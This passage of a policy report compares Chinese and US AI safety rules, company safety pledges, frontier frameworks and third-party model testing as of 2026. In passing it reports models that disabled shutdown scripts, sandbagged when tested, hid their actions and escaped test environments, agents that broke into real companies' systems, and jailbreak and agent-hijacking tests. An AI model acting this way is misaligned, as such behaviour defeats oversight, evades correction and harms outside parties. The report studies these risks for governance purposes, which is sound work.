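Mint adds that users register with a phone number or national ID, and that companies should log attempts to generate illegal content and alert the authorities. Local CAC offices carry out spot checks. Between April and June 2025, officials reported removing 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, some for missing labels.

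These controls have some benefits for ordinary safety. Researchers outside China told the Journal that Chinese chatbots often produce less violent and pornographic content and are less likely to encourage self-harm. But Sheehan said recent tests found them easier to "jailbreak" in English, or trick into giving dangerous information.

Open weights weaken the controls further. When American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared, because it had come from filters on the company's own service.

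Publishing a model's weights may not require registration, so a company could put its model on Hugging Face while still waiting for permission to offer its chatbot in Beijing. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek explain in *Science* that Chinese regulation concentrates on companies that provide AI services and exempts research and the open release of models. They also recognise the danger of extreme misuse and recommend more caution with frontier models.

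### From prohibited content to severe risks

Chinese officials have paid growing attention to risks that the registration tests barely touch. Most of the new documents don't yet bind companies.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is binding, but its new article on AI commits the state to support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China concludes that the article creates no new obligations for developers. The amendment matters more to companies for its penalties, because it raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan.

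In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the policy "implementation guidelines". In it, the agencies name "operational loss of control" as a risk and ask developers to get better at detecting, stopping and reversing improper behaviour by their agents. They also want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

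The policy mainly announces later rules and is not a regulation with its own penalties, although a Reuters report in The Standard describes its provisions as requirements. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

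In July 2026 the Standardization Administration formally approved work on the first of those mandatory standards, which will set basic safety requirements for AI agents that serve the public. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), a report in a Chinese telecoms newspaper, lists China Mobile and two state technical institutes as lead drafters. They are to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, which regulators could then use to decide which products may enter the market. Companies will have to comply only once the final version takes effect.

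The drafters of the mandatory standard can draw on work by TC260, which set up a working group on AI safety in March, as AI Safety in China reported. TC260 also published a 90-page study that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The study concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. If the mandatory standard does the same, a developer could satisfy it without testing whether its agent deceives people.

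Deception is prominent in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260 prepared under the CAC's guidance and released in September 2026. The framework classifies AI risks and recommends responses. Version 1.0 (2024) treated loss of control as a future possibility, with an AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. Version 2.0 (2025) added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in that version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

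Version 3.0 also covers behaviour that researchers have already reported. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, and some broke out of test environments into real systems. The framework classes these cases as inherent risks of models, along with familiar problems such as false answers.

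It also compares open models, whose safeguards users can remove, with closed ones, whose safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit. An American safety researcher would recognise most of these concerns, but the same chapter lists export controls by "certain countries" as a threat to the security of AI supply chains. A Chinese official can therefore treat US chip policy as an AI safety problem.

Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, so a company can release a model without following it. But regulators may use it as a benchmark, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A sensible company will also read it for hints about future rules.

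Two other measures from April 2026 do create duties. One requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, with an additional expert review for certain high-risk projects. This gives China a check during development, well before registration, though the detailed standards have not yet been issued. The other governs AI companions and has applied since 15 July. It requires parental consent for users under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that the measure also requires security assessments and algorithm filings.

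China has therefore added severe risks to its frameworks and policy plans faster than to its release tests. In December 2026, the company in this example still needs to show that its chatbot won't incite separatism, but it doesn't have to pass a comparable test for whether the chatbot would help with a bioweapon.

### Growth and control

The balance could change quickly in either direction. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Chinese AI policy has swung between growth and control since 2017. Leaders loosen the rules and use technology to boost the economy when they think China is behind technologically, and they tighten control, especially over ideology, when they feel strong.

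Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

- From 2017 to early 2020 the government set ambitious goals, spent heavily and regulated little. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11% a year earlier.
- From 2020 to late 2022 the party reasserted control over technology companies.
- After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, leaders saw that China was behind and relaxed some restrictions so that its companies could catch up.
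- DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored their confidence, but the economy was weak.

The theory is difficult to apply to the last period because technological confidence favours control while a weak economy favours growth. Singer and Sheehan point out that these two factors had not conflicted since 2017, and therefore make no firm prediction.

The rules on generative AI fit the account reasonably well. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve it. Even so, companies had to hold back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, and several launched major products once the rules took effect in August (Reuters, via The Standard). Officials were still willing to delay a whole industry to keep control during the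 catch-up period.

In 2026, China seems to be promoting AI and tightening its rules at the same time, rather than swinging from one to the other. Its agent policy promotes wide adoption of agents across the economy and also promises mandatory standards. The final rules on AI companions dropped a requirement for staff to take over conversations in emergencies, but they protect children more strictly than the draft did. With only four periods to compare, it is hard to tell whether policy moves in a real cycle or reacts to events.

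The theory still suggests a risk for agreements, because a Chinese company that promises strict testing while its government feels confident may come under pressure to move faster after a bad year for the economy or an American breakthrough. A general AI law would make the rules more stable, but China doesn't have one. Three groups of scholars have proposed drafts, and a Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that the government was speeding up its research into legislation. Two state media articles in April 2026 had argued against passing such a law yet.

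### The same model under US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law has no exemption for foreign companies. Z.ai's 2025 revenue would be too low for it to count as large, but Alibaba would easily qualify if one of its models crossed the computing threshold.

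If the company is large enough, it has to do two things by the day of release:

1. Publish a frontier safety framework. This has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it protects its model weights and when it brings in outside evaluators.
2. Publish a transparency report on the new model, with a summary of the risk assessments and of any part that outsiders played in them.

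The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. It doesn't include political content, and the First Amendment would rule out most of the Chinese list in the US.

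California lets each company write its own thresholds instead of setting a standard that models must meet before release, and no official tests the model before launch. The law requires the company to comply with its own framework and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that makes modest commitments can easily comply with them.

For the single step of uploading open weights, California requires more of a company than China does. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, so uploading the weights triggers the duty to publish a transparency report, just as launching a chatbot does.

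Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they give officials some information about unreleased systems. China's registration rules have no equivalent because they cover only services offered to the public.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers. This registers the company and doesn't involve testing the model, as Chinese registration does. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omitted this ban.

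Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No other state requires this. An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but the company may release several models between audits.

### Federal access before release

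The federal government comes closer to testing models before release, though its legal basis is less certain. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, so developers can legally refuse to take part.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The tests cover dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, so they are a much better check on severe risk than anything in the Chinese registration process. But CAISI can't refuse a release, and the public learns only what CAISI or the developer chooses to publish.

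Other parts of the government can put pressure on developers that refuse. The Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now face licensing in practice. That seems a fair description of the pressure on the largest companies, but a licence normally comes with published criteria and a way to appeal. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

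The pre-release process is more predictable in China than in the US. A company there can look up how many test questions it needs and what score it must reach, although the CAC still has plenty of discretion. US developers preparing a frontier release have no published standard for what would lead federal officials to object.

For the Chinese company, federal access would be awkward as well as voluntary, given CAISI's other job of looking for backdoors in Chinese systems.

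### Reporting an incident

Deadlines for reporting incidents run from hours to weeks. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, a network operator in China has four hours to report a cybersecurity incident that officials would class as "relatively major" or worse, such as the theft of more than a million people's personal data. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours.

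These deadlines apply to different kinds of events. If hackers steal the chat records of two million users, the company has to tell the CAC within four hours, but SB 53 doesn't count the theft as a critical safety incident (other American laws cover data breaches). If a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, California requires a report even if nobody has been hurt. In China, the company may have no clear duty to report the deception unless it also damages a network or data.

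TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies doesn't fill this gap. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. AI Safety in China found brief references in it to AI-driven cyberattacks but nothing on loss of control. The guide's procedures would still be useful if a developer lost control of a model, because companies are supposed to have response teams, run drills and know which regulator to call. But a Chinese and an American developer could both follow their reporting rules and still have very few similar incidents to compare.

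| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering a generative AI service to the mainland public | State laws: releasing a model trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million. Federal: voluntary access to the most advanced models |
| Tester | The company or an outside assessor, then the CAC, which also makes spot checks after launch | The developer, with independent audits in Illinois from 2028. CAISI tests under voluntary agreements |
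| Publicity | The CAC lists registered services but not their test results | Developers publish safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments. The government need not publish its test results |
| Incident deadline | 4 hours for relatively major cybersecurity incidents, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours from January 2027 |
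| Penalty | Refusal of registration, suspension or removal of the service, and fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million for a first violation. Federal: no penalty for declining access, but the government has used export controls against a developer |

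## What have Chinese companies promised about severe risks, and what have they done?

Chinese registration doesn't test whether a chatbot would help someone make a bioweapon, so developers who test for this mostly do so by choice. Many have publicly promised to look for severe risks, some in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit and more in the AI Safety Commitments that Chinese companies signed that December.

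### What the two texts ask for

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments with 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Signatories promise to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risks, such as a model being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and to publish a frontier safety framework explaining what they will do as a model approaches those thresholds. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.

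The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the MIIT-guided consortium, organised the Chinese commitments. The 17 original signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these commitments with the Seoul ones and finds that some of the wording is identical. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Both include red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

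| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese safety commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, with internal and external red-teaming | Assess safety before release, then keep testing, including red-teaming and checks that the model behaves as intended |
| Disclosure | Publish a safety framework and report the model's capabilities and limits | Be open about the model's capabilities, limits and risks |
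| Thresholds | Set them in advance and explain what happens when a model reaches one | None |
| Response to a serious risk | Don't develop or deploy the model if the risk stays above the threshold | Manage vulnerabilities and fix them promptly |
| Open source | No separate clause | Take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Broader duties to protect data and critical infrastructure |

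The lack of thresholds is the biggest difference. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model gives real help with making a pathogen. If it has followed the Seoul text, it has already told the public what it will do. Under the Chinese text, it has to run the test and deal with the problem, but it can decide how serious the result is after seeing it, when a delay would cost the company the most. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown on them.

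The open-source clause covers something the Seoul text neglects and most Chinese developers do. But "appropriate" leaves each company to judge what is enough.

### Who signed, and why

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, although MiniMax and another start-up, 01.AI, joined later. The other Chinese companies have not said publicly why they didn't join. The organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, so they had the chance to sign, but Singer warns against assuming that they weren't interested.

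One likely reason is that two foreign governments were asking them to sign. Signing would have meant making promises on a sensitive subject before China's own regulators had taken a position. The domestic text avoided that problem because the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the MIIT, announced it, so companies that signed were siding with the ministry in charge of their industry. It also committed them to less, since it had no thresholds.

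In Singer's view, China tends to launch its own version of an idea before joining an international version. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. A domestic version lets officials present the idea as Chinese, which makes it easier to defend at home.

In July 2025, companies signed an updated text at Shanghai's annual AI conference, including five that had not signed in December. The session was hosted by CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that serves as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the update calls for companies to assess more carefully how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse.

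DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, did not endorse the text that says more about severe risks, and neither did some other important companies, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* DeepSeek's reasons aren't public, and its December signature still stands.

### Safety frameworks

Companies that signed in Seoul were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several were late, and xAI had only a draft. By November 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

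Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, two years after the Seoul summit, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Z.ai has therefore broken the most specific promise any Chinese developer has made about severe risk. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework either, but the Chinese commitments don't require one.

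Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the most complete Chinese framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings, and a developer whose model gets close to one should add protections and oversight before continuing. "Red lines" mark unacceptable risks, and crossing one can lead to limits on further development or release. For example, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework names existing sets of test questions for measuring this.

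The two organisations also tested Chinese and foreign models against the framework in seven areas, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and no model crossed a red line. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so its methods should be fairly easy for foreign researchers to follow.

The framework was meant as a model for other developers, but eleven months later the three Chinese companies in the index still had not published their own. Shanghai AI Laboratory depends less on selling models than a start-up does, so it loses less money from a delay.

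### Published test results

Chinese companies have rarely published safety results of any kind. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the developers published model-specific safety results for only 31 of them, and for only nine by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

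These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the count treats a minor update the same as a flagship model and can't include private tests. SemiAnalysis also gave no figure for American companies, which publish safety reports for some of their major models. On the other hand, the 31 include results on subjects such as toxic language and privacy. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

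Tencent improved on this record in November. On the 4th, it announced its Hy4 model and promised to publish, within days, the weights and system cards, which report a model's tests and limits (Tencent, 2026). The main card is 81 pages long and includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, according to the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke describes Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to publish such evaluations.

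Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 gave people more help with breaking into software, and concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, by Sunil and Baptista, also describes an incident Tencent disclosed in October, in which AI agents it was using to test other companies' models browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud business had sought information from an Alibaba mapping service. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised tighter control of its agents' internet access.

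DeepSeek has been less open. Thorbecke reports that it commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier tests for self-replication and cyberattack skills, which DeepSeek reportedly ran but did not publish. DeepSeek also says it red-teams its models throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*.

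Several people told Graylin and colleagues that US chip restrictions make Chinese models less safe by leaving labs with less compute for testing. A lack of compute may partly explain the limited testing, but it can't explain why a company keeps the results of completed tests private or doesn't write a framework.

### Delays and limits on release

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a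 public reason for delaying the release of open weights.

Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking features for vetted security partners. It also started a public record of flaws, listing 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. This gave defenders some useful warning, but only two weeks of it. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

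The restrictions were also temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting control with Z.ai's choice to publish the weights after its tests. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer restrict access to the model. Epoch AI's Firefox results came after that, in October.

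Moonshot instead limited what Kimi K3.1 Pro itself could do in cyberattacks. It announced the limits in October and published the weights in November. Tencent similarly trained Hy4 on defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on breaking into systems and building hacking tools.

Limiting what an open-weight model learns in training is better protection than teaching it to refuse. A user who removes the refusals regains the skills behind them, but must train the model further to add skills it never learned. The drawback is that these limits can also hinder defensive work, because finding a flaw to fix it requires much of the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it.

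Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Thorbecke sees this as a sign that the company takes safety more seriously, but lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba's earlier decisions to keep models closed were commercial. A closed model is easier to control, so the decision helps safety even if Alibaba made it for money. But it is poor evidence of what Alibaba would do if safety and profit conflicted.

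ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety is even weaker evidence. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team and ranks alongside the company's main AI divisions. Most of its reported work is finding, generating and cleaning training data. Good data can make a model safer, but none of the work described involves testing for dangerous capabilities or deciding whether to hold back a release.

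### What outside testers found

The US government has published some of the most detailed tests of a Chinese model. In July 2026 CAISI examined how well Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted misuse:

- It refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that openly stated a malicious purpose. Publicly known tricks for getting around safeguards made little difference.
- It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an obviously malicious framing.
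- It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate.
- None of 31 public methods for hijacking an AI agent worked on it. Against attacks designed for each model, it lasted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's capabilities were also less dangerous. It scored 21.4% on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for the more restricted Mythos Preview. A weaker model with weaker safeguards may be no more dangerous overall than a stronger model with good ones.

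CAISI's comparison of safeguards also depends on how it ran each model. It tested the American models as ordinary customers receive them, with extra filters, but ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service. The GLM-5.2 results are therefore a fair guide to the safeguards in the downloaded model, but they may understate the protection in Z.ai's own app.

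CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, so a Chinese reader may distrust its findings. But CAICT, a Chinese state institute, has also found weak safeguards. In November 2025 it reported on 15 programming models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the models CAICT tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

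CAICT invited companies to register models for a new round of testing in 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies that expect poor results can choose not to register.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a closed test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, The Standard reported. Mint reports that the company also began a review after researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. American models have caused at least as much trouble, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents that July, it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models proved less useful.

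Concordia AI's risk monitor is more useful for following change over time. It tests models from 15 developers for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, and combines each model's capabilities and safeguards into a risk index. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

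In the monitor's results, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all areas, while the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had risk levels that spiked early and then fell in some areas. Those declines suggest that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards when they work on them.

The results for 2026 are less encouraging. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the monitor in July, so changes in the tests could account for some of the increase.

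### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies' behavior more broadly. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their scores. The experts graded against fixed standards, so every company could have done well.

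| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
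| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, on a scale where an A is worth 4. But the gap between the best and worst American companies is larger than the gap between the two averages, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above an F for their plans to deal with existential risks, and none scored above a D+.

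Companies that publish little will do badly in an index like this one, even if they test carefully in private. Of the Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey. The index also leaves out Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it missed the GLM-5.3 delay, Moonshot's cyber limits and Tencent's system card. These developments would probably raise the Chinese average in a later edition, especially if the institute added Tencent.

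The institute largely credits Chinese regulation for the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, since neither company had published a framework. One criticism in the report is that leaving severe risks entirely to government guidance is "complete passivity".

### American companies have weakened their promises

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic retreated from this commitment in version 3.0 and recommends that it reverse the change. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

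A reasonable argument for that condition is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, less careful developers may build the same dangerous models. But competitors are most likely to keep going when a pause would be expensive, so the condition would let the company continue in exactly the cases the original pledge was for.

American frameworks have other gaps. Some lack measurable thresholds or independent audits, and OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group. xAI has no procedure that ties release decisions to whether a model crosses a threshold.

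Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. They would do so only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. Whether the American companies hold back now depends partly on Chinese companies, most of which have never said what would make them stop.

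The leading American companies still do more than most Chinese ones. They have published frameworks and let outsiders test some of their models before release. Because Anthropic's old promise is in writing, anyone can see that the company weakened it. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published thresholds that could be compared with their later behaviour.

### Are the Chinese promises symbolic?

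Critics of the companies' safety promises have plenty of evidence. Z.ai has not kept the promise it made at the AI summit in Seoul, and few companies publish test results. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority of their own. That attitude gives them little reason to do more than the registration tests require.

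Singer replies that industry pledges in China have led to law before. In 2019 and 2020 the same industry alliance issued recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline, which became a foundation for the binding rules of 2022 and 2023 on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. On this view, companies that signed the pledge in December 2024 were getting an early look at future regulation.

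Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and both dealt with online content, which the party already wanted to control. Its interest in severe risks varies more from one risk to another. Thorbecke argues that officials who care so much about control won't want autonomous machines acting outside it. That is a good reason to expect rules on loss of control inside China, but a weaker reason to expect rules against misuse abroad by someone who has downloaded a Chinese model. Beijing let DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish their strongest open models in 2026, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials didn't see an unacceptable risk in doing so.

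There are some signs that binding rules are coming. The state is drafting its mandatory standard for AI agents, and officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke. A November report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors include staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax and Huawei. The report doesn't commit these companies to its recommendations, but it shows that some of their staff know what a stronger promise would include.

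If Chinese labs treat safety as a matter of compliance, a binding rule would change their behaviour much more than another pledge. American companies have responded to rules in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and Europe approached.

The earlier Chinese pledges took roughly two to four years to become rules. At that pace, the December 2024 commitments would become binding by the end of 2028. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require each frontier developer to test for catastrophic risks and have a safety framework. If officials instead turned the commitments into law as they stand, companies would have to test their models but would not have to hold one back, whatever the results.

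## Which international arrangements have Chinese companies joined?

Most Chinese developers have made their safety promises within China. The Seoul commitments, with three Chinese signatories, are still the clearest case of Chinese companies joining an international arrangement on severe risks. Chinese developers are largely absent from several other arrangements that are open to companies. A few important bodies admit only governments or their institutes, so a company's absence from them is not evidence that it is unwilling to take part.

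### The Frontier Model Forum

No Chinese company is known to belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which developers work together on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Member companies fund the Forum and sit on its board.

The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria don't exclude Chinese companies. According to its *Membership* page, a company must be able to build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside testing and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

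The leading Chinese labs would probably meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement for membership. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Even the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro is within that limit.

The safety criteria are harder to meet. Z.ai has shown that it can delay a release, but it had no published framework in June 2026. Tencent's system card for Hy4 would help an application, although it is narrower than guidelines covering all of Tencent's models. No application or rejection is public, so it is unclear whether any Chinese company has tried to join.

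It would be awkward for a Chinese company to apply to the Forum now. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors in order to detect distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Moonshot or DeepSeek joined, the American members would have to keep this work from a member that was helping to fund the Forum.

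### Codes that developers can sign

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is open to companies that provide such models in the EU. Signing gives them a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral, but no Chinese developer. Among US developers, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

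Signing the code would be a bigger step for a Chinese developer than joining the Seoul commitments. Signatories with the most powerful models promise to write a safety framework, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act if it puts a model on the European market, but it has to show compliance another way.

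The G7 countries have a lighter arrangement, the Hiroshima reporting framework. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has run it since February 2025. Developers answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Companies from outside the G7 can take part. The first reports, in April 2025, included answers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from a Chinese developer. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so a Chinese company that answered would be supporting a process in which its government had no say.

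At India's AI summit in February 2026, companies made commitments that require even less. They promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, and to test models better in different languages and cultural settings. Most of the companies were American or Indian, and the organisers announced no Chinese developer among them.

It is unclear whether the organisers invited any Chinese companies. The summit opened on 16 February, the day before Chinese New Year, when few Chinese executives would want to travel. India has also banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020. Either is a more likely reason for staying away than reluctance about safety, because these promises would have required very little of a Chinese lab.

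### Technical standards

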